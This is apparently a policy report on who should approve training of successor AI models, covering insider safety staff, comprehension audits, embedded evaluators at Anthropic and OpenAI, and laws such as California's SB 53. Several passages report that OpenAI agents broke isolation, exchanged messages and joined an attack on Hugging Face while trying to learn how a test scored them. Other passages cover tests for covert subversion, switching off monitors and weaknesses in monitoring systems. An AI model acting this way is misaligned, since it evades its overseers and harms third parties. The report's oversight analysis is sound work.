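The number of results matters a great deal. Suppose a bank estimates that each of 1,000 loans has a 1% chance of defaulting in a year. It should expect about ten defaults. If the defaults are independent and the estimate is right, 20 or more would occur only about once in 300 years, so a supervisor who saw 20 could challenge the bank after a single year. (In reality defaults cluster in recessions, so the supervisor would need longer.)

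Suppose a developer claims that each training run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the true figure is 2%. After 20 runs, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 82% if the developer is right and 67% if it is wrong. After two decades of yearly runs without a catastrophe, outsiders would therefore have very little evidence about which figure is right. Aviation has a milder form of this problem. The 737 MAX flew passengers for 17 months before the first crash, and until then nothing in its record showed that the certification was faulty.

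Developers make smaller predictions that outsiders could check sooner. Before training starts, a developer might forecast in its safety case how well the new model will do at hacking or how often it will try to get around its controls. The developer can measure both a few months later. If its forecasts were usually too optimistic, outsiders would have some reason to distrust the next one, just as a bank's past defaults are a reason to distrust its risk model. This works only if the developer records the forecast before training and cannot revise it afterwards.

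Repeating a developer's tests should in some ways be easier than repeating a pollution reading. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a saved copy of a model stays the same, so a second team can rerun the same tests and compare the results. The team needs access to the model, enough computing power and the developer's exact settings. It does not need to know more about AI than the developer, just as the technicians in Gujarat did not need to know more about dyeing cloth than the factory owners. It would need much deeper expertise to judge whether good test results mean that the next model is safe to train.

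## Safety staff and researchers as approvers

Most people with the expertise to judge whether a successor model should be trained already work for the developers, so one proposal is to let them decide. The argument assumes that the decision requires knowledge of models the company has not released, that only the company's staff have this knowledge, and that staff who see a danger can act on it. If all this is true, safety staff and researchers would make better approvers than outsiders, who see far less, or executives, who usually gain more from approval.

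The claim about unreleased models is mostly right. Whoever approves a run has to forecast how the new model will behave, and the best evidence is how the latest internal model has behaved recently and whether the controls around it worked. Outsiders may see less of this evidence in future. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers what developers would do with models good enough to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to use such models only internally, and four expected a public release.

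However, part of the decision needs no inside knowledge. A researcher who has studied a model for months can estimate better than an outsider how likely it is to escape its controls, but she has no better basis for judging how much of that risk outsiders should have to accept.

### What insiders believe, and why

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, about one in seven of the 182 they invited. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

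In a study by Field and colleagues, 20 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart from that study, count only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Field and colleagues had an AI model sort the answers for their charts, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the reasons people gave. They also recruited some participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI, so the study cannot show how common the worry is among AI researchers in general.

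Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One participant who had left a frontier developer attributed this to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and the mistaken arguments that progress would stall. Other participants pointed out that people who already believe in the technology tend to leave universities for these companies. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, adds that companies answer to investors and have every incentive to exaggerate.

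The interviews don't show whether experience or recruitment explains the difference. Insiders are probably better forecasters if the cause is experience, but if it is recruitment, a panel of insiders would share much the same outlook before seeing any test results. Participants also reported that their colleagues tended to think as they did, so asking several people at one company may add little to asking one. Universities have a bias too. One doctoral student said that academics who raise these scenarios risk ridicule.

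Participants disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when a model crosses them. A former employee of a frontier developer called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the danger it should catch. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought that a line would block useful work if drawn early and be useless if drawn late.

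That remark captures the choice between fixed rules and expert staff. An expert can see that a run is dangerous even when it stays within every limit. But managers can pressure an expert, whereas they can get around a published limit only by rewriting it, as Anthropic has done with its research threshold, and other people can see the change.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. This preference is reasonable, but it also suits the participants who work at frontier developers, because a report burdens their employers much less than a halt. Field has since proposed that a US government centre regularly interview researchers at the leading companies under a promise of anonymity. Officials would then learn what staff expect separately from what their employers announce. The interviews would give the government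 early warning without requiring any researcher to stop a training run.

### Whether staff still understand their own work

Knowledge of safety procedures can be patchy even inside a company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) quotes a former OpenAI employee who wrote that details of these procedures were "very siloed" and that staff could not easily find out whether the company had kept its promises.

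Automation is making this worse. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that people in his field are becoming less able and less willing to answer fully for work that models have done. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one wrote, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, said Anthropic had reached a stage of AI adoption at which people step in only when something goes wrong.

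A researcher can understand an experiment without reading every line of it, just as the head of a laboratory understands work she did not do herself, but she needs to have learned the subject. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

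Bodkin and colleagues want to test understanding directly, through what they call a comprehension audit. An independent examiner chooses a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it. The examiner then calls in the people responsible at short notice and questions them for perhaps 90 minutes. They have to explain what the work does, why they made their choices and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers. On every important aspect, at least one of them must answer adequately.

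If the team fails, the company must pause the work and any release or internal use that depends on it until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Managers may not discipline anyone for a poor answer, which gives staff less reason to cheat.

The examiner can check only a sample. If a quarter of the work is not properly understood by anyone, the chance that 17 random audits all miss the problem is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. If that share is 5%, 17 audits find a failure only about 58% of the time, and the examiner needs 90 to be 99% sure of finding one.

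No developer has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot would occupy two examiners full time and take about 150 hours of company staff time, plus the effort of giving the examiners access. One advantage is that the pause follows from the grade, so no employee has to volunteer an objection. However, the examination does not require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do this reliably. A team could therefore pass by knowing exactly how it will train the successor, even if it has little idea what the successor will do.

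Bodkin and colleagues argue that human attention is already declining, based on code changes that 224 organisations accepted into public software projects, most of them for AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI help, and to 46% for the rest. The share of changes without detectable AI help that were reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%.

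The fall looks less like neglect given that the typical regular contributor was submitting about 2.8 times as much code as before. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as many lines, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the earlier rate. Reviewers may be working as hard as ever and failing to keep up. Some code may also need fewer comments because it contains fewer mistakes. Frontier developers keep their code private, so this is only indirect evidence about them, but it fits what Selsam and roon describe.

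### The record of safety teams

Staff who understand a danger must also be able to act on it. OpenAI's record is the best documented. Its Superalignment team was meant to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month that both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. As he left, Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune, the team never received the computing power that OpenAI had promised. The computing power matters more than Leike's remark when judging whether such a team could serve as an approver, because a team that cannot run its own tests has little basis for objecting.

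OpenAI created a separate Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024 without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to work on healthcare, and OpenAI divided the team's work among several others.

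Neither change proves that OpenAI punished anyone for objecting. Candela described his move as a return to hands-on work, and the company says it rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group to bring in fresh perspectives. But a person who expects to hold a post for about a year may hesitate to use a veto that makes enemies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee included five senior staff members when the company created it in May 2024. Within a year, only two still held the same or similar jobs.

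Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and the company broke up his team. He wrote that neither OpenAI "nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up a large sum. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that it would change the terms. The agreements would have weakened an approver even if OpenAI never enforced them, because a safety officer whose advice is ignored has few means of pressure beyond resigning and explaining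 why.

More recently, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Wiblin's late 2026 podcast commentary *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The three said that the company gave each of them a different, weak reason in meetings held at the same hour. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without describing it, and the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation into leaks. A company may dismiss people who leak its secrets, but the researchers' colleagues cannot tell whether that was the reason, and the uncertainty alone may make them more cautious.

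Anthropic has attracted fewer complaints of this kind. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly quit within a single week in February. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

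Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees there must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* later noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Giving up money makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried that the race would force it to "cut corners" later. His resignation is therefore evidence about the pressure on staff, but not evidence that Anthropic overrode anyone.

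Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern rises with seniority, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

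These posts partly support the case for insiders, since two team leaders could contradict their employer's public optimism under their own names. They also show that knowing about the danger does not necessarily lead people to stop. Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Hubinger gave a similar view of the state of the science, and he still works at the company.

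### Equity, promotion and loyalty

Suppose a safety researcher has $5 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will lose her job if she blocks an important run. Objecting has an expected cost of $500,000, which she bears alone, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer decision. The threat to her job matters more than the effect on the share price, because one delay may not move the price much. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced that it had postponed a run.

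The prospect of promotion is a subtler source of pressure. A researcher's managers decide what she works on, how much computing power she gets and whether she leads a team, and they will remember who delayed the last model. She can feel this pressure without being threatened, just as authorized representatives at Boeing felt pressure that often came without an order.

Loyalty may be the strongest influence on people who joined because of safety concerns. A researcher who believes her company is the most careful one may see blocking its model as helping a less careful company win. Coxon said that fear of OpenAI and China within Anthropic could amount to "excessive paranoia", which made it easier to justify going ahead. People who reject this reasoning tend to leave, which makes the remaining staff more likely to approve the next run.

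Staff have some protection. Those at Anthropic and Meta can report breaches anonymously or in confidence, OpenAI's guidelines give several managers a veto, and some laws protect whistleblowers. Most of these measures suit an employee who has found a broken rule, but someone who thinks a training run is too dangerous even though it meets every rule has only an opinion to defend against her managers. A company could protect such employees too, for example by letting shares vest on schedule for anyone it dismisses within two years of a safety objection.

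### The case for trusting staff anyway

Staff objections have changed developers' decisions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model's honesty. Outsiders could not have raised them because none had used the model for long enough. Wiblin thinks that objections from staff and critics have achieved a lot for the modest effort behind them, because many people at these companies want to do the right thing and executives fear that researchers will quit or refuse to join a company they think is behaving badly. OpenAI's employees showed how powerful that fear can be in 2023, though they used it to bring back a chief executive.

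This influence depends on the company needing its researchers. Field and colleagues interviewed a professor who expected that need to shrink as models took over the work, until researchers "become irrelevant". Staff would then have the least power over successor training when models did the largest share of it.

Outside approvers, by contrast, may lack the inside knowledge to tell a dangerous run from a safe one. They can then either approve everything, which adds no safety, or block runs on suspicion, which delays harmless work as often as dangerous work.

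Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has the same doubt about governments. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, he argued that officials could not yet design good safety standards for frontier models and would probably make existing practice worse. He also expects better AI to change which standards are possible and desirable. He called trusting the developers "the best option on the table" for now, but he compared the present system to a company that publishes unaudited accounts. He favours private organisations that would check whether developers keep their own promises. Ball disclosed that he advises one such organisation without pay and holds a small stake in an AI insurance company.

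Ball wrote five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack weakens the case for trusting developers, but it does not show that officials would have written better rules. His argument is strongest against rules that tell engineers which safeguards to build, and has less force against rules about who must agree to a training run and what they must be able to explain. A regulator could require comprehension audits without taking a position on how to train a model. In Gujarat, changing who chose and paid the auditors led them to report more honestly, without any change to the pollution limits.

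Insiders' interests also mostly favour approval, so their objections are more informative than their consent. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous. Staff under pressure object to only 30 of those, and they mistakenly object to 45 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 75 runs they oppose, 40% are dangerous, four times the average. Of the 925 they accept, 7.6% are dangerous, only slightly below the average of 10%. With numbers like these, a company has good reason to let safety staff block a run and to protect those who do, but much less reason to treat their approval as enough, since they did not object to 70 of the 100 dangerous runs.

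## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are employed by an outside organisation but work inside the developer, with access to its models, data and staff. They could therefore combine the inside knowledge of the developer's safety staff with the independence of outside critics.

### The September pledges

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, according to Mowshowitz.

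On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI's foundation already had a safety committee on its board, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised outside evaluators, so the accord added more commitments for the other four.

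The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Information that is crucial to a company's business can also be crucial to judging how dangerous its model is. Companies also worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, a reasonable fear when one nonprofit works with several competitors. On 14 October METR proposed its own conditions, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

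### METR at Anthropic

The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

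Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted information. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits, while UA.News describes these as categories that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. Excluding architecture could matter for a successor model, because a change in a model's design can make its reasoning harder to monitor.

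Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report on those terms. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. METR has the highest level.

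Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that six people cannot audit all of Anthropic, but they could examine one training run closely. The larger difference is authority, since a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, and the regulator can order it to change what it does.

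### What deeper access revealed

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November, is the best evidence of what evaluators can learn inside a company. Sam McCandlish said in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the study began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it, so it does not test the programme's October terms.

METR had much less access and time in September, when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, through the kind of remote connection that customers use, and Anthropic could edit the summary. For the November study, METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff over eleven weeks. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration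 was clear once METR added the internal models.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The difference between "not yet" and "plausibly" matters because a doubling of progress is part of the test for Anthropic's automated research threshold.

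The nonprofit METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could challenge Anthropic this precisely only because it had the company's private figures.

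An outsider can also catch mistakes in a lighter review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR later used similar evidence itself, from informal polls and interviews in which staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR's warning in May that people estimate such gains poorly applies to these answers too.

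METR's publication rights have grown. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another chapter of the August report, states that Anthropic could veto its publication but redacted nothing. For the November study, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's redactions have also grown. In October 2025, METR judged the company's cuts to a report on sabotage by its models justified on balance, but Anthropic cut far more from the November study. Deeper access probably explains both changes, since it produces evidence that competitors would want.

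In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend this division, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for trusted outsiders. They accept that publishing how much computing a company devotes to its internal models could push rivals to speed up, which supports McCandlish's argument that the redacted material might help others go faster. But under this division the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the evaluator's independence becomes more important.

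### Earlier tests of monitoring and the Hugging Face investigation

Evaluators have also tested the systems that are supposed to catch misbehaving models. METR's David Rein spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the premises. They also found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page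 report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut.

In August, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal its answers. Readers would have had little reason to believe a reassuring account of the agents' motives if it had come from OpenAI itself.

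OpenAI gave the researchers only six days on site, two at first and the rest when it invited them back, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators therefore have the same problem as the companies' own researchers, who increasingly use one model to explain another's work.

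### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use, the stages that matter most for successors.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four could serve as steps in a safety case. OpenAI is providing selected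 unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, computing power and conversations with researchers.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Both will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

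Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. If a researcher mentions that a model tried to switch off a monitor, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently, for example from the logs, or gets an attestation (a formal confirmation) from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule has a sound purpose, because employees can be wrong about events they did not witness. But it lets the company withhold evidence against itself. Apollo's right to report refusals reduces the problem. Suppose a quarter of the statements Apollo submits are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of those and 20% of the harmless ones, perhaps to protect secrets. Then 57% of the refused statements are damaging, more than twice their share of all statements. A reader who learns of a refusal therefore has good reason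 to be suspicious, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. An employee therefore cannot warn Apollo discreetly. Staff have reason to be careful. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, its stated reason involved sharing information during an outside safety collaboration.

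METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within that run and have access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

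Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model is often still internal when a company decides whether to build on it. A planned follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 would also cover how test results influence release decisions.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even so, it is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a possible future buyer.

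### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics said these terms were much weaker than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he knows better than most what the earlier investigators needed.

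Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the agreements as better than nothing and thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, which asked for less than Altman had promised.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's answer is a fair defence of a pilot, and the Transluce follow-up suggests access may grow. But METR had broader terms at Anthropic a month earlier, so OpenAI had a working example of what Altman had promised.

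### Who controls the evaluators

In every arrangement so far, the developer chose the evaluator. It is unclear from the reported terms who could end an assessment early, but developers are not obliged to admit these evaluators, so they could presumably ask them to leave. The arrangements differ more in pay, length and publication.

| Arrangement | Pay | Length | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
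| METR's review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment | No fee | One review | METR, but Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | No fee | About 11 weeks | METR, with redactions it could disclose |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | No fee | Not reported | METR, with narrow redactions it can dispute |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | No fee for METR; not reported for Redwood | Three weeks | Both, but only a broad summary, with undisclosed redactions |
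| Apollo at OpenAI | Not reported | Four months | Apollo, with redactions and the attestation rule |
| METR at OpenAI | No fee | Not reported | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Six weeks | Transluce, except on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Goodfire, which reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

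METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for these assessments, which removes the incentive that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient. However, the companies have given it access and free use of their models, and an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing inside these companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR's record suggests that it resists this pressure, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and Anthropic's public report understated in November. But a developer can choose a more lenient evaluator instead. Audits required by law may not solve this problem. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028, so developers will still hire their own auditors.

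Anthropic also has not yet had to accept a finding that plainly hurts its business. The news that its research had sped up came out two weeks before its share sale and may have attracted as many investors as it worried. A harder test would be a report that its newest model deceives users.

Under the terms reported by late November, embedded evaluators are told what is happening and have some opportunity to advise, but they cannot veto a training run, and a bad finding does not automatically stop one. Findings have led to repairs, as at OpenAI in the summer. Twenty-five days after METR's November reports, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, but the timing alone does not show that METR influenced the decision.

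There are good reasons not to give outside evaluators more power yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Good scores may only show that training taught the model to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR, which would gain power from the role she is questioning. A veto would also give developers that choose their own evaluators a strong reason to pick ones who would never use it.

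Without a veto, evaluators have to rely on publicity, which has been slow. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic had finished training two more.

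## What current laws require companies to tell governments

Embedded evaluators see only what a developer has agreed to show them, but a law can force a developer to disclose more. By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted laws on frontier models. These laws are almost entirely about what developers must disclose, and none of them gives an official the right to approve the training of a successor model.

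### The federal reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. Companies had to describe the run, report who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and submit the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

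Biden's order did not let the Commerce Department refuse a training run, but the department would have known about one in advance. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any such run they planned to start within six months. The department had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Computing power is a rough measure of a model's danger, because a better algorithm can produce a stronger model with fewer operations. But it is useful to a government that wants early notice, because a company knows its computing budget before training starts and learns what the model can do only afterwards.

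### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from training a model until they could shut it down. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether systems were deployed in high-risk settings. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) still uses the same size threshold, 10^26 operations, to decide which companies it covers, but it mostly requires them to provide documents.

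A company falls under the law as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, but starting the run does not require it to report anything. Most duties concern catastrophic risk and apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.

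A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

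Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All but one of the listed kinds of incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet this definition, since nobody was hurt and the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. In September Newsom asked for advice on extending the reporting duty to loss-of-control events, which suggests that his office also saw this gap.

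If a large developer fails to report, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The penalty usefully turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework without figures, such as xAI's, is hard to breach, and a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

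SB 53 does not let the state order a pause in training. To force changes at OpenAI, California has gone to court.

### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 also protects an employee who reports that a training run is too dangerous, even if the run breaks no rule. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe this. If the employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A developer also may not use a contract, such as an exit agreement with a secrecy clause, to prevent such a report.

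Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting dangers anonymously and give each person who reports one a monthly update. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. OpenAI's directors had no such guarantee in 2023 and depended on management for information.

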